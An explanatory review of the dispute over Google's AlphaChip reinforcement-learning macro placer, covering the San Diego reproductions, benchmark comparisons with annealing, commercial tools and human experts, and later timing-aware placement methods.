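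The group estimated that its training runs on Google's public Ariane circuit were about 2.6 times slower than the one Google had documented, and it let them run longer to compensate. The rerun is therefore a better test of layout quality than of Google's claim about speed. To check its set-up, the group compared its proxy costs on this circuit with Google's best, 0.787. The San Diego runs reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the checkpoint, so the group evidently trained the program at least as well as Google had on that circuit.

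Goldie and colleagues also said that the 2023 runs stopped too early. They judged from the four training curves posted by the San Diego group that two runs had diverged and two were still improving. Markov cites the group's reply that Google's instructions for the public code did not mention training until convergence. The group's later experiments found that longer training improved some chip metrics and worsened others. One would expect such mixed results if the proxy tracks the finished chip poorly, but they are an awkward defence of stopping early in a comparison of methods, since users of AlphaChip would normally train until the score stops improving.

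For the 2025 study, the group doubled the recommended 200 rounds to 400 and kept the best layout from the whole run. If training still failed on a large circuit, the group tried up to two more times before recording a failure. Retries matter because AlphaChip's training is not deterministic, so one run can converge while another on the same machine, with the same circuit and random seed, does not.

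However, rounds are not comparable across versions of the code, because Google had reduced the placements in each round from 1,024 to 256, saying that this helped training. The doubled run therefore generated 102,400 placements, half as many as 200 rounds under the old setting. The new version also made smaller updates to the network and increased the penalty for an infeasible placement from −1 to −4, so the two San Diego studies tested noticeably different programs.

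### Test circuits and chip generation

All the circuits in the 2023 comparison of finished layouts used 45 nm or 12 nm technology. Goldie and colleagues argue that this was unrepresentative, because manufacturers of chips below 10 nm typically print a single layer in several passes, which causes routing congestion at lower densities. They also say that Google engineers had advised the group running the comparison to adjust the reward's weights for the older technologies. Markov replies that wirelength scales with the size of a layout, so researchers can still use older circuits to test how well a placer minimises it. That is a good argument about wirelength, but it does not extend to congestion or timing.

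The rerun added two kinds of 7 nm test. The group ported its own three circuits to ASAP7, the academic process model, and ran them through the full commercial flow. It also converted Google's public Ariane into standard design files and made versions two and four times as large. Google's files lack the timing and layout data needed for a full flow, so the group reports only proxy cost and HPWL after cell placement for the Ariane circuits. The study has no post-route results for a circuit in a real factory's 7 nm process.

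The group used the same reward weights for every technology. This leaves open whether AlphaChip would do better with weights tuned for each one. Such tuning would need many results from the full flow, and a fair test would also tune the weights for annealing, which minimises the same score.

Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing the TPU blocks it used as test circuits, but they remain private. Goldie and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper also reported results on Ariane, and that a 2021 follow-up used public circuits from a 2015 placement contest. Markov says that circuits in sets like the contest's have only a handful of macros each, so they are a weak test of a macro placer.

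Goldie and colleagues complained in turn that the San Diego group had not supplied the exact netlists behind its 2023 results despite more than ten requests. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not regenerate the clustered netlists, because the clustering program gave different results each time. For the rerun they wrote a version that accepts a random seed, and they have published all the code, scripts and data for the journal paper.

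An appendix to the 2025 paper lists ten criticisms of the earlier study and gives the remaining gap for each as "None", but some gaps remain. The rerun used half as many GPUs and collectors as the *Nature* paper, which probably had only a small effect on quality, and it could not use Google's test blocks.

The comparison by Cheng and colleagues also left out an option that Google now recommends, placing the standard cells with DREAMPlace instead of the older force-directed method. They excluded it from the main study because they were testing the claims of the 2021 *Nature* paper. At a reviewer's suggestion they tried it on three circuits, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, so they are on the project's website and not in the journal version. The published comparison therefore tests the method in the *Nature* paper, and is weaker evidence about the best version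 of AlphaChip available today.

### What each placer knows at the start

Google used cell positions from a commercial tool to break up badly balanced clusters, but did not mention this in the *Nature* paper. Markov considers the omission serious because the results may have depended on help from commercial software. Goldie and colleagues say that the policy never receives the positions and that the step is a minor detail, documented in the public code since June 2022.

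In 2023, the San Diego group replaced the real positions with meaningless ones, putting every component at the same point. On the 45 nm Ariane, the real positions led to up to 10 per cent less routed wire than the meaningless ones. Goldie and colleagues called this test contrived, because stacking everything at one point produces useless clusters. They ran their own test on one TPU block, skipping the rebalancing step and setting the clustering program to make more even clusters instead. Wirelength fell by 0.8 per cent and TNS got 5 per cent worse.

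In a comment on *Updates Spark Uproar* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), a reader objected to how Google tested, in its addendum to the *Nature* paper, whether initial positions matter. The test used a single block with between a quarter and a twelfth as much wire as the original five. The block was also sparsely filled, which makes a bad layout unlikely, so the result cannot establish that initial positions never matter.

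Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with the newer code on the 7 nm Ariane, and added a run with no position information.

| Cell positions used for clustering | Routed wirelength (µm) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the commercial tool | 1,026,239 | −184 | 0.965 |
| All at the centre | 984,576 | −79 | 0.933 |
| All at the lower left | 951,872 | −113 | 0.925 |
| All at the upper right | 992,912 | −83 | 0.939 |
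| None | 975,230 | −82 | 0.986 |

The real positions gave the longest wires and the worst timing. With one run per row, the timing differences could easily be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that AlphaChip needs a commercial placement to do well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their earlier finding. The change could come from the newer code, the longer training, the different technology or luck. The latest San Diego evidence supports Google on whether AlphaChip needs a commercial placement. Markov's complaint about disclosure is separate, because readers of the original paper could not have reproduced a step that it did not describe.

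The simplest remedy is to give every placer the same information or to report results with and without it. The main 2025 comparison did neither. AlphaChip and annealing worked from clusters made with the commercial tool's positions, while RePlAce and the human experts received no initial placement.

### When to measure the result

Mirhoseini and colleagues took their final figures after a stage called PlaceOpt, which includes global routing, while the San Diego group used post-route results. In Google's production flow, a third party carried out clock tree synthesis and detailed routing after PlaceOpt, so the *Nature* figures appear to come from a stage before the clock tree existed. In Chen and Han's study, timing after global routing was a good guide to the final ranking, but the clock tree was already in place by then. That result therefore doesn't apply directly to PlaceOpt, and the *Nature*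 timing figures are weaker evidence about finished chips than they first appear.

A comparison can avoid this problem by reporting metrics from both stages for the same layouts. The San Diego group's public repository does this for some of its results. Google has not published post-route metrics for the five blocks.

### The public record

Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, lost his job at Google in March 2022, around the time the company declined to publish the manuscript. He sued for wrongful dismissal, alleging retaliation for raising concerns about fraud in the AlphaChip research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator said Chatterjee had told him he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". In July 2023, the court rejected Google's request to dismiss the case, allowing the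 retaliation claim to proceed without deciding whether the allegations about the research were true.

In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note saying that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that the journal was investigating. At about the same time, it retracted a 2021 commentary that had welcomed the paper. Andrew Kahng, who wrote the commentary, was by then senior author on the San Diego study. The retraction notice said that new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

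A year later, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum in which the paper's authors described the method in more detail, including the initial placement. Goldie and colleagues say a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* has not retracted the paper. Markov says the addendum resolved none of the major concerns.

Markov's own article, published in *Communications of the ACM* in late 2024, combined the *Stronger Baselines* and San Diego results and concluded that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the *Nature* study had substantially undermined its integrity. Goldie and colleagues objected that Markov had presented *Stronger Baselines* as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he was a co-author. They also said he had not disclosed that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. An author note in the preprint,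 Markov (2023), does say that he had previously worked at Google.

The ACM has since attached an expression of concern to Markov's article and says it is investigating "the content and transparency of disclosure". The notice was still there in 2026. The ACM does not say in it that the technical findings are wrong, and the San Diego results do not depend on the article. But *Stronger Baselines* and the article are not independent assessments, because Markov contributed to both.

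Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Google's authors are defending their own method, Kahng and his colleague Chung-Kuan Cheng helped write RePlAce, and Markov has worked for a tool vendor. This makes results that others can rerun more valuable than either side's assurances. The 2023 San Diego paper was invited and had no peer review, as Goldie and colleagues point out. The 2025 version went through two rounds of review at a journal.

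### What production use shows

Google's other main argument is that it uses AlphaChip for real products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in their successor Trillium, and seven in the Axion processor. They say that AlphaChip handled a growing share of blocks in each TPU generation and beat human experts by a widening margin. They also report that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

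Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own technology even though it was inferior, perhaps on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. Markov has no direct evidence, and Google's repeated use of AlphaChip over several generations makes it less likely that the layouts were poor.

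Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts that experienced engineers are willing to manufacture, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. Google has not said which blocks it chose, how many attempts each one took, or how a commercial placer or a well-tuned annealing program would have done on them. In the early production flow, an annealing step also adjusted the layout after AlphaChip had placed the macros, which shortened the wires by about 1 per cent. Google later replaced this step with a faster method for choosing the macros' orientation.

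Successful use also does not show that the proxy cost is a good reward. Engineers check layouts with the full design tools before using them in a product, and can reject any that score well on the proxy but perform badly. The proxy therefore only has to lead the policy to a good layout some of the time. A team without the time or tools to check layouts would depend on the proxy much more heavily.

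A more informative test would use shared circuits, let each side tune its own method, and have a neutral party run the rest of the flow. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 but did not receive any. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published work in which researchers outside Google had reproduced the *Nature* paper's claims.

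## What the comparisons with commercial tools, annealing and human experts found

The 2025 San Diego study provides the main public evidence on how AlphaChip's finished layouts compare with those from other methods. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each in 45, 12 and 7 nm technology, for nine test cases. MemPool Group is the largest design, with 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. Experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego made the human layouts, taking less than 12 hours over each. Below, "AlphaChip" means the version fine-tuned from Google's checkpoint unless the text says otherwise.

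| Test case | Lowest proxy cost | Shortest routed wires | Best TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | Annealing | Annealing | Human |
| Ariane, 12 nm | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human and AlphaChip from scratch (tie) |
| Ariane, 7 nm | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human |
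| BlackParrot, 7 nm | Annealing | Commercial placer | Commercial placer |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | AlphaChip | Commercial placer | Commercial placer |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | AlphaChip | Commercial placer | Annealing |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | AlphaChip | Commercial placer | Human |

The best method depended heavily on the metric. Annealing usually came first on the score that AlphaChip trains on, the commercial placer nearly always had the shortest wires, and human experts usually had the best timing. On the 45 nm Ariane, the commercial placer's wires were only 2 per cent longer than annealing's, but its timing was the worst of all the methods, with a total negative slack of −197 ns.

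The layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the best TNS in any of the nine cases, but picking one of six layouts at random would also miss the best one in all nine about one time in five.

### AlphaChip against each alternative

A count of first places doesn't show how often AlphaChip came close, so the next table compares it with one alternative at a time, using the study's figures for the same nine cases.

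| Alternative | Shorter routed wires than AlphaChip | Better TNS than AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Commercial placer | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The comparison with human experts gave the clearest result. In five of the six BlackParrot and MemPool Group cases, the human layout beat AlphaChip's on all five post-route metrics (cell area, wirelength, power, WNS and TNS). In the sixth, the 45 nm MemPool Group, it lost only on area, by 0.05 per cent. On Ariane, the human layouts had better TNS in all three technologies but longer wires in two. AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost in all nine cases, so choosing between the two layouts by proxy cost would have selected the one with worse TNS every time.

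If the two were equally good, nine wins out of nine would happen by chance one time in 512. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the nine cases are three designs repeated in different technologies, and a design that suits human placement at 45 nm probably suits it at 7 nm too.

The commercial placer used 9 to 34 per cent less wire than AlphaChip. It may have had an advantage, because Cheng and colleagues gave its macro positions to the synthesis tool that produced the netlist every method then had to place. The synthesis tool could have chosen gate sizes that suited the commercial layout, but the group did not measure this effect. It can't explain the whole gap, though, since the commercial placer also used much less wire on the test case for which Google supplied the netlist.

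### Whether annealing is still superior

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the annealing and human baselines "remain superior to the latest AlphaChip", with statistically significant differences in proxy cost and post-route metrics. The nine cases support this for human experts, but only partly for annealing.

Annealing produced wirelengths 11 to 20 per cent shorter than AlphaChip's in all six Ariane and BlackParrot cases. On MemPool Group, their wirelengths were within 2.5 per cent of each other, and AlphaChip's was shorter in two of the three technologies. AlphaChip also had the lower proxy cost on every version of MemPool Group.

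AlphaChip may have done better on the largest design because a trained policy handles large designs better, or because annealing had a time limit. To keep every annealing run under 12 hours, the researchers allowed 18,000 iterations on Ariane but only 4,500 on MemPool Group, where AlphaChip trained for about 90 hours.

Neither AlphaChip nor annealing clearly wins on timing. According to the paper's text, AlphaChip had better TNS than annealing in six of the nine cases, but the figures in its table give five. The count reaches six only if it includes AlphaChip's from-scratch runs, one of which beat annealing on the 12 nm Ariane. By geometric mean, annealing's TNS was 11 per cent smaller in magnitude than AlphaChip's, but without the 45 nm MemPool Group it would be 8 per cent larger.

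Luck also affects individual cases. In the main comparison on the 7 nm Ariane, AlphaChip beat annealing on timing, −105 ns against −141 ns, but that annealing result was the worst of the group's ten runs. AlphaChip's layout had better timing than the layouts from five of those runs and worse timing than the other five.

The claim of statistical significance is better supported for wirelength than for TNS. All ten annealing layouts had shorter wires than all nine layouts from AlphaChip trained from scratch. The longest annealing wirelength was 904,774 micrometres, and the shortest from AlphaChip was 985,154. Average TNS differed by only 2.1 standard errors, which is borderline for samples this small. These repeated runs did not use Google's checkpoint, but the one fine-tuned run on this circuit also had longer wires than any of the annealing layouts.

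Overall, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on the two smaller designs and matched it on the largest. Timing was roughly equal, and annealing used far less computing.

### Google's Ariane at three sizes

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods on Google's public 7 nm Ariane and on versions made from two or four copies of its netlist. These circuits lack the data needed for timing analysis, so the table gives HPWL after cell placement, in micrometres, with the proxy cost in brackets.

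| Macros | AlphaChip | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 938,528 (0.761) | 804,228 (0.750) | 745,370 (0.946) | 931,105 (1.126) |
| 266 | 1,876,365 (0.735) | 1,623,056 (0.729) | 1,510,219 (0.951) | 1,868,380 (1.111) |
| 532 | 3,893,091 (0.707) | 3,423,907 (0.693) | 3,049,402 (0.992) | 3,827,163 (1.233) |

On the original circuit, the commercial placer used 21 per cent less wire than AlphaChip, but its proxy cost was 24 per cent higher because it packed components more densely and had more estimated congestion. Without routing and timing results, nobody can tell whether AlphaChip's extra space would have been worth the extra wire. The comparison with annealing is clearer because annealing had less wire and a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip at every size.

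The larger versions test how each method copes with growth. A placer could handle the doubled circuit by laying out the original twice, side by side, which would need about twice the wire. Cheng and colleagues therefore define the loss from scaling as

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{\text{HPWL}_k}{k \times \text{HPWL}_1} - 1$$

where $\text{HPWL}_k$ is the wirelength of the circuit that is $k$ times as large. A value of zero means the placer did no worse than copying its own layout. For the version with 532 macros, $\alpha$ was 0.037 for AlphaChip, 0.064 for annealing, 0.023 for the commercial placer and −0.022 for RePlAce. AlphaChip therefore lost less from scaling than annealing did, though annealing again had fewer iterations on the larger circuit and still finished with 12 per cent less wire.

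These figures depend on Google's checkpoint. Trained from scratch, AlphaChip used 52 per cent more wire on the doubled circuit than two copies of its own smaller layout would need. On the quadrupled circuit, the group stopped trying to train from scratch after three attempts of 200 rounds each, because the reward stayed flat. Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, which is consistent with this result if those runs started from a pre-trained policy. But a company without a suitable pre-trained policy may not be able to train one from scratch on a block of that size.

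### Computing cost

Cheng and colleagues compared the computing that each method used on the 45 nm BlackParrot, converting GPUs to CPUs at Google's rate.

| Method | Elapsed time | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned from the checkpoint | 64 hours | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 57 hours | 19,068 |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 896 |
| Commercial placer | 20 minutes | 2.6 |
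| RePlAce | 19 minutes | 0.3 |

The first row leaves out the cost of pre-training the checkpoint, and the commercial placer's row leaves out the licence fee. At the cloud prices the group quotes, the fine-tuning run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Neither sum matters much to a company designing a chip. The elapsed time may matter more, since an engineer who changes the netlist can get a new layout from the commercial tool in 20 minutes but has to wait almost three days for one from AlphaChip.

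A method that needs less compute per run can also try more layouts. On the 7 nm Ariane, ten annealing runs take about 8,700 CPU-hours, compared with 12,200 for one fine-tuning run of AlphaChip. The best of the ten annealing layouts had a TNS of −37 ns, much better than AlphaChip's −105 ns and the human expert's −82 ns. An engineer would have to run all ten layouts through the full flow to find the best one, but that adds little to the total compute for a circuit of this size.

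### Evaluations by other groups

Most published work on RL placement does not help a buyer. Cheng and colleagues point out that for many RL placers introduced since 2021, the published results cover only old contest circuits and include no post-route figures. Work published in 2026 mostly tests other placers, so it provides only indirect evidence about AlphaChip.

Partcl, a chip-design start-up, and Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, ran a contest called the *macro place challenge 2026*. They ranked entries by AlphaChip's proxy cost on 17 old IBM circuits, using annealing and RePlAce as baselines but not AlphaChip itself. The winning team, Archgen, averaged 0.951, according to naveenvenkat, which is 35 per cent below RePlAce's 1.458. Archgen's program generated varied starting layouts, some of them with an analytical placer, then made millions of trial moves and kept those that lowered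 the score. It did not train a policy. Direct search can therefore lower AlphaChip's proxy cost substantially, but the contest does not show how AlphaChip would have done under the same rules.

The contest also shows how much the ranking of baselines depends on the circuits. RePlAce had a lower proxy cost than annealing on all 17 IBM circuits, averaging 1.458 to annealing's 2.125. In the San Diego study, annealing had the lower proxy cost in all nine cases.

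Because the organisers did not trust the proxy to pick the main winner, they planned to run the seven best entries through OpenROAD on 45 nm designs, including one or two that entrants had not seen. They would then compare WNS, TNS and area with the baselines. An entry could not win the main prize if its timing was worse than both baselines on any design. If no entry qualified, the entry with the lowest proxy cost would win a prize instead. Naveenvenkat gives no post-route result for Archgen's layouts.

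*PlaceReasoner-Beta* introduces a placer that uses vision-language models and a benchmark that scores placers on routed results. The benchmark has eight designs, each in a square outline and in one twice as long as it is wide. Compared with classical baselines, the placer cut TNS by 61 per cent on the square designs and 53 per cent on the elongated ones. It was the only method tested that routed all eight elongated designs with no more than two rule violations, so success on square blocks does not guarantee success on other shapes. The same team built the placer and the benchmark, so others still need to confirm these results.

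Academic tools can also perform better than they do at their default settings. An abstract in SIGDA's *2025 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) Table of Content* describes a way to choose how densely a placer should pack the cells. With this setting tuned, an academic placer consistently matched or exceeded commercial tools and achieved 60 per cent better TNS than leading academic rivals.

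Companies have given conflicting reports. Goldie and colleagues describe production use, and Cheng and colleagues cite an industrial group that combined Google's code with annealing to handle blocks that are not rectangular, though the group tested it on private circuits. But Thomas Andersen, a vice-president at Synopsys, which sells competing software, said in 2026 that the use of RL in core design algorithms "hasn't really panned out". Neither side has published layouts that others could check.

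### What a buyer or reviewer should ask to see

- Post-route WNS, TNS, power, wirelength and rule violations for every layout, all from the same flow. The proxy cost belongs in the same table, so that readers can see whether it ranked the layouts correctly.
- Every run, including those that failed to converge, instead of the best one. How many runs are enough depends on the metric. With the spread that Cheng and colleagues measured on the 7 nm Ariane, one run each would reveal the difference in wirelength between AlphaChip and annealing. For a 50 ns difference in average TNS to equal two standard errors, each method would need about 14 runs.
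- Strong baselines, which means at least a current commercial placer, a well-tuned annealing program and an analytical placer. The vendor should say how much tuning each one received, and whether the baselines could use as much computing time as the new method.
- Equal starting information. If the netlist or the clusters came from a flow that had already run one of the competing placers, the test should be repeated with a netlist that did not.
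- Public designs with many macros and realistic outlines. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* points out that about half of the circuits in ChiPBench have no macros, and that components fill only about 30 per cent of the space, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in practice. The San Diego designs are 68 per cent full. A few hidden designs guard against tuning to the public ones, and a buyer can use its own blocks for this.
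- The full cost of a layout, including pre-training, failed runs and the time engineers spend choosing among the results.

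## Repairing the reward: later measurements, learned predictors and expert layouts

AlphaChip's proxy cost has no term for timing, and its layouts had worse TNS than the human experts' in all nine San Diego test cases. An engineer who wants a better proxy can write the missing terms by hand, train a predictor on results from later in the design flow, or infer a reward from existing expert layouts. Each method produces another proxy, so each needs its own check for layouts that score well but turn out badly. Several of the programs below follow gradients or search directly instead of training a policy, but an RL placer could use the same scores as rewards.

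### Timing terms written by hand

The simplest repair keeps wirelength as the objective but makes some wires count for more. In net weighting, the placer minimises

$$\sum_{e} w_e\,\text{WL}_e + \lambda D$$

where $\text{WL}_e$ is the wirelength of net $e$, $D$ is a density penalty, and the weight $w_e$ is larger for nets on slow paths. According to the survey *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025), static methods fix the weights before placement, while dynamic methods update them as the cells move, which is more accurate. DREAMPlace 4.0 is dynamic. It runs a timing analysis at intervals during placement and adjusts the weights gradually, carrying over part of each earlier adjustment.

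A net weight pulls on every pin in the net, including pins that don't need to move. *Timing-Driven Global Placement by Efficient Critical Path Extraction* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a net that carries a signal from pin A to pins B and C. B has time to spare, but C lies on two late paths, with slacks of −400 and −500. Net weighting uses the worst slack and pulls all three pins together. Moving B gains nothing and may lengthen other nets enough to make them late. The weight also ignores the −400 path, although shortening the wire to C would help both paths.

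Their program, Efficient-TDP, instead adds a force between individual pairs of pins on late paths:

$$PP = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\left[(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2\right]$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ grows each time the pair appears on a late path, so the weight of C's connection reflects both paths. The distance is squared because the delay of a bare wire grows with the square of its length. When the team replaced the square with HPWL, the average TNS was 2.3 times as large.

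The choice of paths also matters. One circuit had 26,300 late end points, but the 26,300 worst paths reported by the standard timing program led to only six of them, because each end point can have thousands of nearly identical paths. Shi and colleagues instead took the worst path to each end point, which covered all of them and ran six times as fast.

On eight contest circuits, plain DREAMPlace's TNS was on average 6.9 times Efficient-TDP's, and DREAMPlace 4.0's was 2.75 times. Timing analysis made the two timing-driven programs, Efficient-TDP and DREAMPlace 4.0, about five times slower than plain DREAMPlace, but both finished within 20 minutes. Net weighting made the results worse on one circuit, superblue10. DREAMPlace 4.0 produced 11 per cent more wire there than plain DREAMPlace, and WNS went from −26.1 to −31.9 ns.

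These figures come from timing estimates made before clock tree synthesis and routing. The squared distance also assumes wires without buffers, where delay grows with the square of length. Later tools add buffers, which make delay roughly proportional to length, so part of the improvement could disappear by the end of the design flow.

Chen and Han took DREAMPlace 4.0's layouts through the whole flow on the five ChiPBench circuits they used for testing. Their average WNS and TNS were 1.17 and 1.29 times Hier-RTLMP's, compared with 1.61 and 1.92 for plain DREAMPlace. This is better than one would expect, given Chen and Han's finding that timing estimated before clock tree synthesis hardly predicts how finished layouts rank. A plausible explanation is that an early analysis may be too crude to predict which of two layouts will be faster but still correctly identify which connections need to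 be short.

### Dataflow, hierarchy and the edge of the chip

*Hier-RTLMP* (Kahng, Varadarajan and Wang, 2023) uses information that wirelength leaves out: the hierarchy in the engineers' original description of the circuit, which shows which parts belong together, and the flow of data between those parts. Human designers plan large chips in a similar way. Re2MaP, which also relies on hand-written cost terms, did better in Chen and Han's comparison, with average WNS and TNS of 0.89 and 0.61 times Hier-RTLMP's. Knowledge of the circuit can therefore compensate for many missing measurements.

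Such terms can take little computing time. *DG-RePlAce* (2024) adds artificial nets that pull components together along the flow of data. On MemPool Group, placement took 122 seconds with these nets and 68 without. The greater difficulty is that choosing the terms takes expertise, and a rule that works on one kind of chip may fail on another.

Pushing macros to the edge of the chip is a good example. Macros in the middle split the remaining space into separate regions, and wires between cells in different regions have to go around. Experienced engineers therefore tend to line the macros up along the edges. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, put this habit into the reward of their placer, MaskRegulate:

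$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{wire}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term rewards reducing HPWL, and the second rewards moving a macro closer to the edges. The paper calls the second term regularity, but it measures only distance to the edges, not whether similar macros form neat blocks.

MaskRegulate also changes the policy's task from filling an empty chip to adjusting a rough layout by DREAMPlace, one macro at a time. Every macro already has a position, so the reward can include a move's effect on all the macro wiring. That alone makes it more accurate than the reward of a placer that starts from an empty chip, which can count only the macros placed so far. With the edge term removed, the adjusting policy still reached a lower HPWL than MaskPlace, an RL placer with nearly the same network.

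Xue and colleagues finished the layouts for eight contest circuits in Innovus. Compared with MaskPlace, MaskRegulate reduced routed wirelength by 17 per cent on average, horizontal routing overflow (demand beyond the available tracks) by 73 per cent, and TNS by 38 per cent. This is good evidence that the new reward and task improve on macro HPWL.

The reward still has no timing term, which the paper lists as a limitation. On superblue5, MaskRegulate's layout had 5 per cent less routed wire than DREAMPlace's and its macros were closer to the edges, but its timing was worse, with a worst negative slack (WNS) of −74.8 ns against −58.9 ns for DREAMPlace. The edge measure is a poor guide by itself. Of the five placers tested, DREAMPlace ranked second on it but last on routed wirelength and congestion.

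Kahng, Varadarajan and Wang warn that forcing macros to the edge stops working when a chip has so many macros that they must stack several deep. The results on superblue10 fit this warning. That circuit has 1,629 macros by one count, more than twice as many as any of the other seven, and MaskRegulate's routed wirelength on it was the same as MaskPlace's, although its TNS was still 37 per cent better. MaskRegulate's results on ChiPBench were also uneven, very good on ariane133 and bad on ariane136, which is another reason to test a hand-written preference on the circuit where it will be used.

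### LaMPlace: a predictor turned into a map

An engineer who cannot write down what makes a layout fast can try to learn it from examples. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPlace*, trained a predictor on 1,200 finished placements, 200 for each of six circuits. For each measure, such as WNS or congestion, it adds up a contribution from every pair of macros:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i<j} a^{(k)}_{ij}\, r_{ij}^{\,k}, \qquad k \in \{1, 0, -1, -2\}$$

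$r_{ij}$ is the distance between macros $i$ and $j$. A neural network computes the coefficients $a_{ij}$ from the netlist, including the number of paths through standard cells that link the two macros. The negative powers let the formula penalise crowding as well as distance. For example, if a pair contributes $2r + 50/r$, that contribution is lowest at a distance of 5 and rises as the macros move closer together or farther apart.

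The coefficients do not depend on where the macros are, so the program computes them once per circuit. It can then quickly calculate how much placing a macro on each grid square would add to the predicted score. LaMPlace uses the resulting map, or mask, in the same way that MaskPlace and several later programs use a map of added wirelength. LaMPlace puts each macro on one of the best legal squares, repeats this from 50 random starts, and then tries 20 rounds of swapping macros in the best layout.

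The cleanest comparison is with WireMask-EA, which runs the same search with a map of macro HPWL. LaMPlace had better WNS on all eight circuits and better TNS on six. It also learned to put macros near the edges, although the formula has no term for edges. On superblue4, this gave it about 14 times as much macro HPWL as WireMask-EA, but about a fifth as much HPWL once the standard cells were placed.

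LaMPlace's abstract reports average improvements of 43.0 per cent in WNS and 30.4 per cent in TNS, but the results section swaps the two figures. The results table supports the results section. Summed over the eight circuits, LaMPlace's TNS is 43.0 per cent better than that of ChiPFormer, the best rival, and its WNS is 30.4 per cent better. Most of the improvement comes from superblue16, where ChiPFormer did extremely badly. Without that circuit, the improvements are 5 per cent in TNS and 13 per cent in WNS.

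The training labels are the weakest part of the method. Geng and colleagues took them from a timing analysis after cell placement but before clock tree synthesis, a stage at which Chen and Han found almost no correlation with final WNS. An appendix reports results for three of the circuits after routing in Innovus. On superblue16, which was not in the training set, LaMPlace kept the best WNS and TNS of the four placers. On superblue18, also not in the training set, its WNS went from the best before routing to the worst afterwards, at −89 ns compared with −50 ns for ChiPFormer, while its TNS moved from third place to first. Optimising the learned score improved timing on one unseen circuit and gave a mixed result on the other, a difference that became clear only after routing.

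### PPAPlace: labels from after global routing

PPAPlace, Chen and Han's placer, takes its labels from after global routing, where timing ranks layouts much as the final result does. It also has a fuller description of the layout than LaMPlace, in two parts:

- The first is a 64 by 64 grid with five numbers per square: the density of cells, the density of pins, the presence of macros, a congestion estimate similar to RUDY, and the overlap of the nets' bounding boxes. A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, turns the grid into 256 numbers.
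- The second is a graph with a node for each macro and an edge wherever two macros share a net. Each node carries the macro's position, size and number of pins, among other things. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, turns the graph into another 256 numbers.

A small final network combines the two and predicts WNS, TNS, power and area. For training, Chen and Han kept 500 successful DREAMPlace layouts for each of ten circuits. Producing the 5,000 labels took about 63 hours with 16 parallel processes, and would have taken more than 18 times as long if the measurements had been made after detailed routing. Training took 45 minutes.

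A placer needs to know which of two layouts is better more than it needs exact timing figures. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for each pair of layouts of the same circuit:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; -(y_i - y_j)(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. If the true values are 1.0 and 0.5 and the predictions are 0.2 and 0.6, the order is wrong and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the order is right, the penalty is zero. A network that gave every layout the same score would also escape the penalty, so the loss needs its second part, the ordinary squared error.

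Chen and Han wrote all the inputs as smooth functions of the coordinates. The program can therefore trace a prediction back through both networks and calculate how a small move of each component would change it. PPAPlace uses these gradients in two ways. CoOpt adds the predicted timing to DREAMPlace's own objective:

$$\text{wirelength} + \lambda_d\,\text{density} + \lambda_p\,(\widehat{\text{WNS}} + \widehat{\text{TNS}})$$

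with both timing measures scaled so that lower is better. DREAMPlace runs 200 iterations without the timing term, because the predictor has never seen a layout as disordered as a random start, and then the weight $\lambda_p$ rises gradually. Refine starts from a finished layout by any placer, moves the macros 30 small steps along the gradient, removes overlaps, and places the standard cells again.

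The table gives the average post-route results on five circuits outside the training set, as ratios to Hier-RTLMP's, so lower is better.

| Placer | What guides it | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Wirelength and density | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| LaMPlace | Predictor with pre-route labels | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| DREAMPlace 4.0 | Wirelength weighted by early timing | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Re2MaP | Hand-written cost terms | 0.89 | 0.61 |
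| PPAPlace, Refine only | Predictor with post-global-routing labels | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| PPAPlace, CoOpt only | The same predictor | 0.83 | 0.57 |
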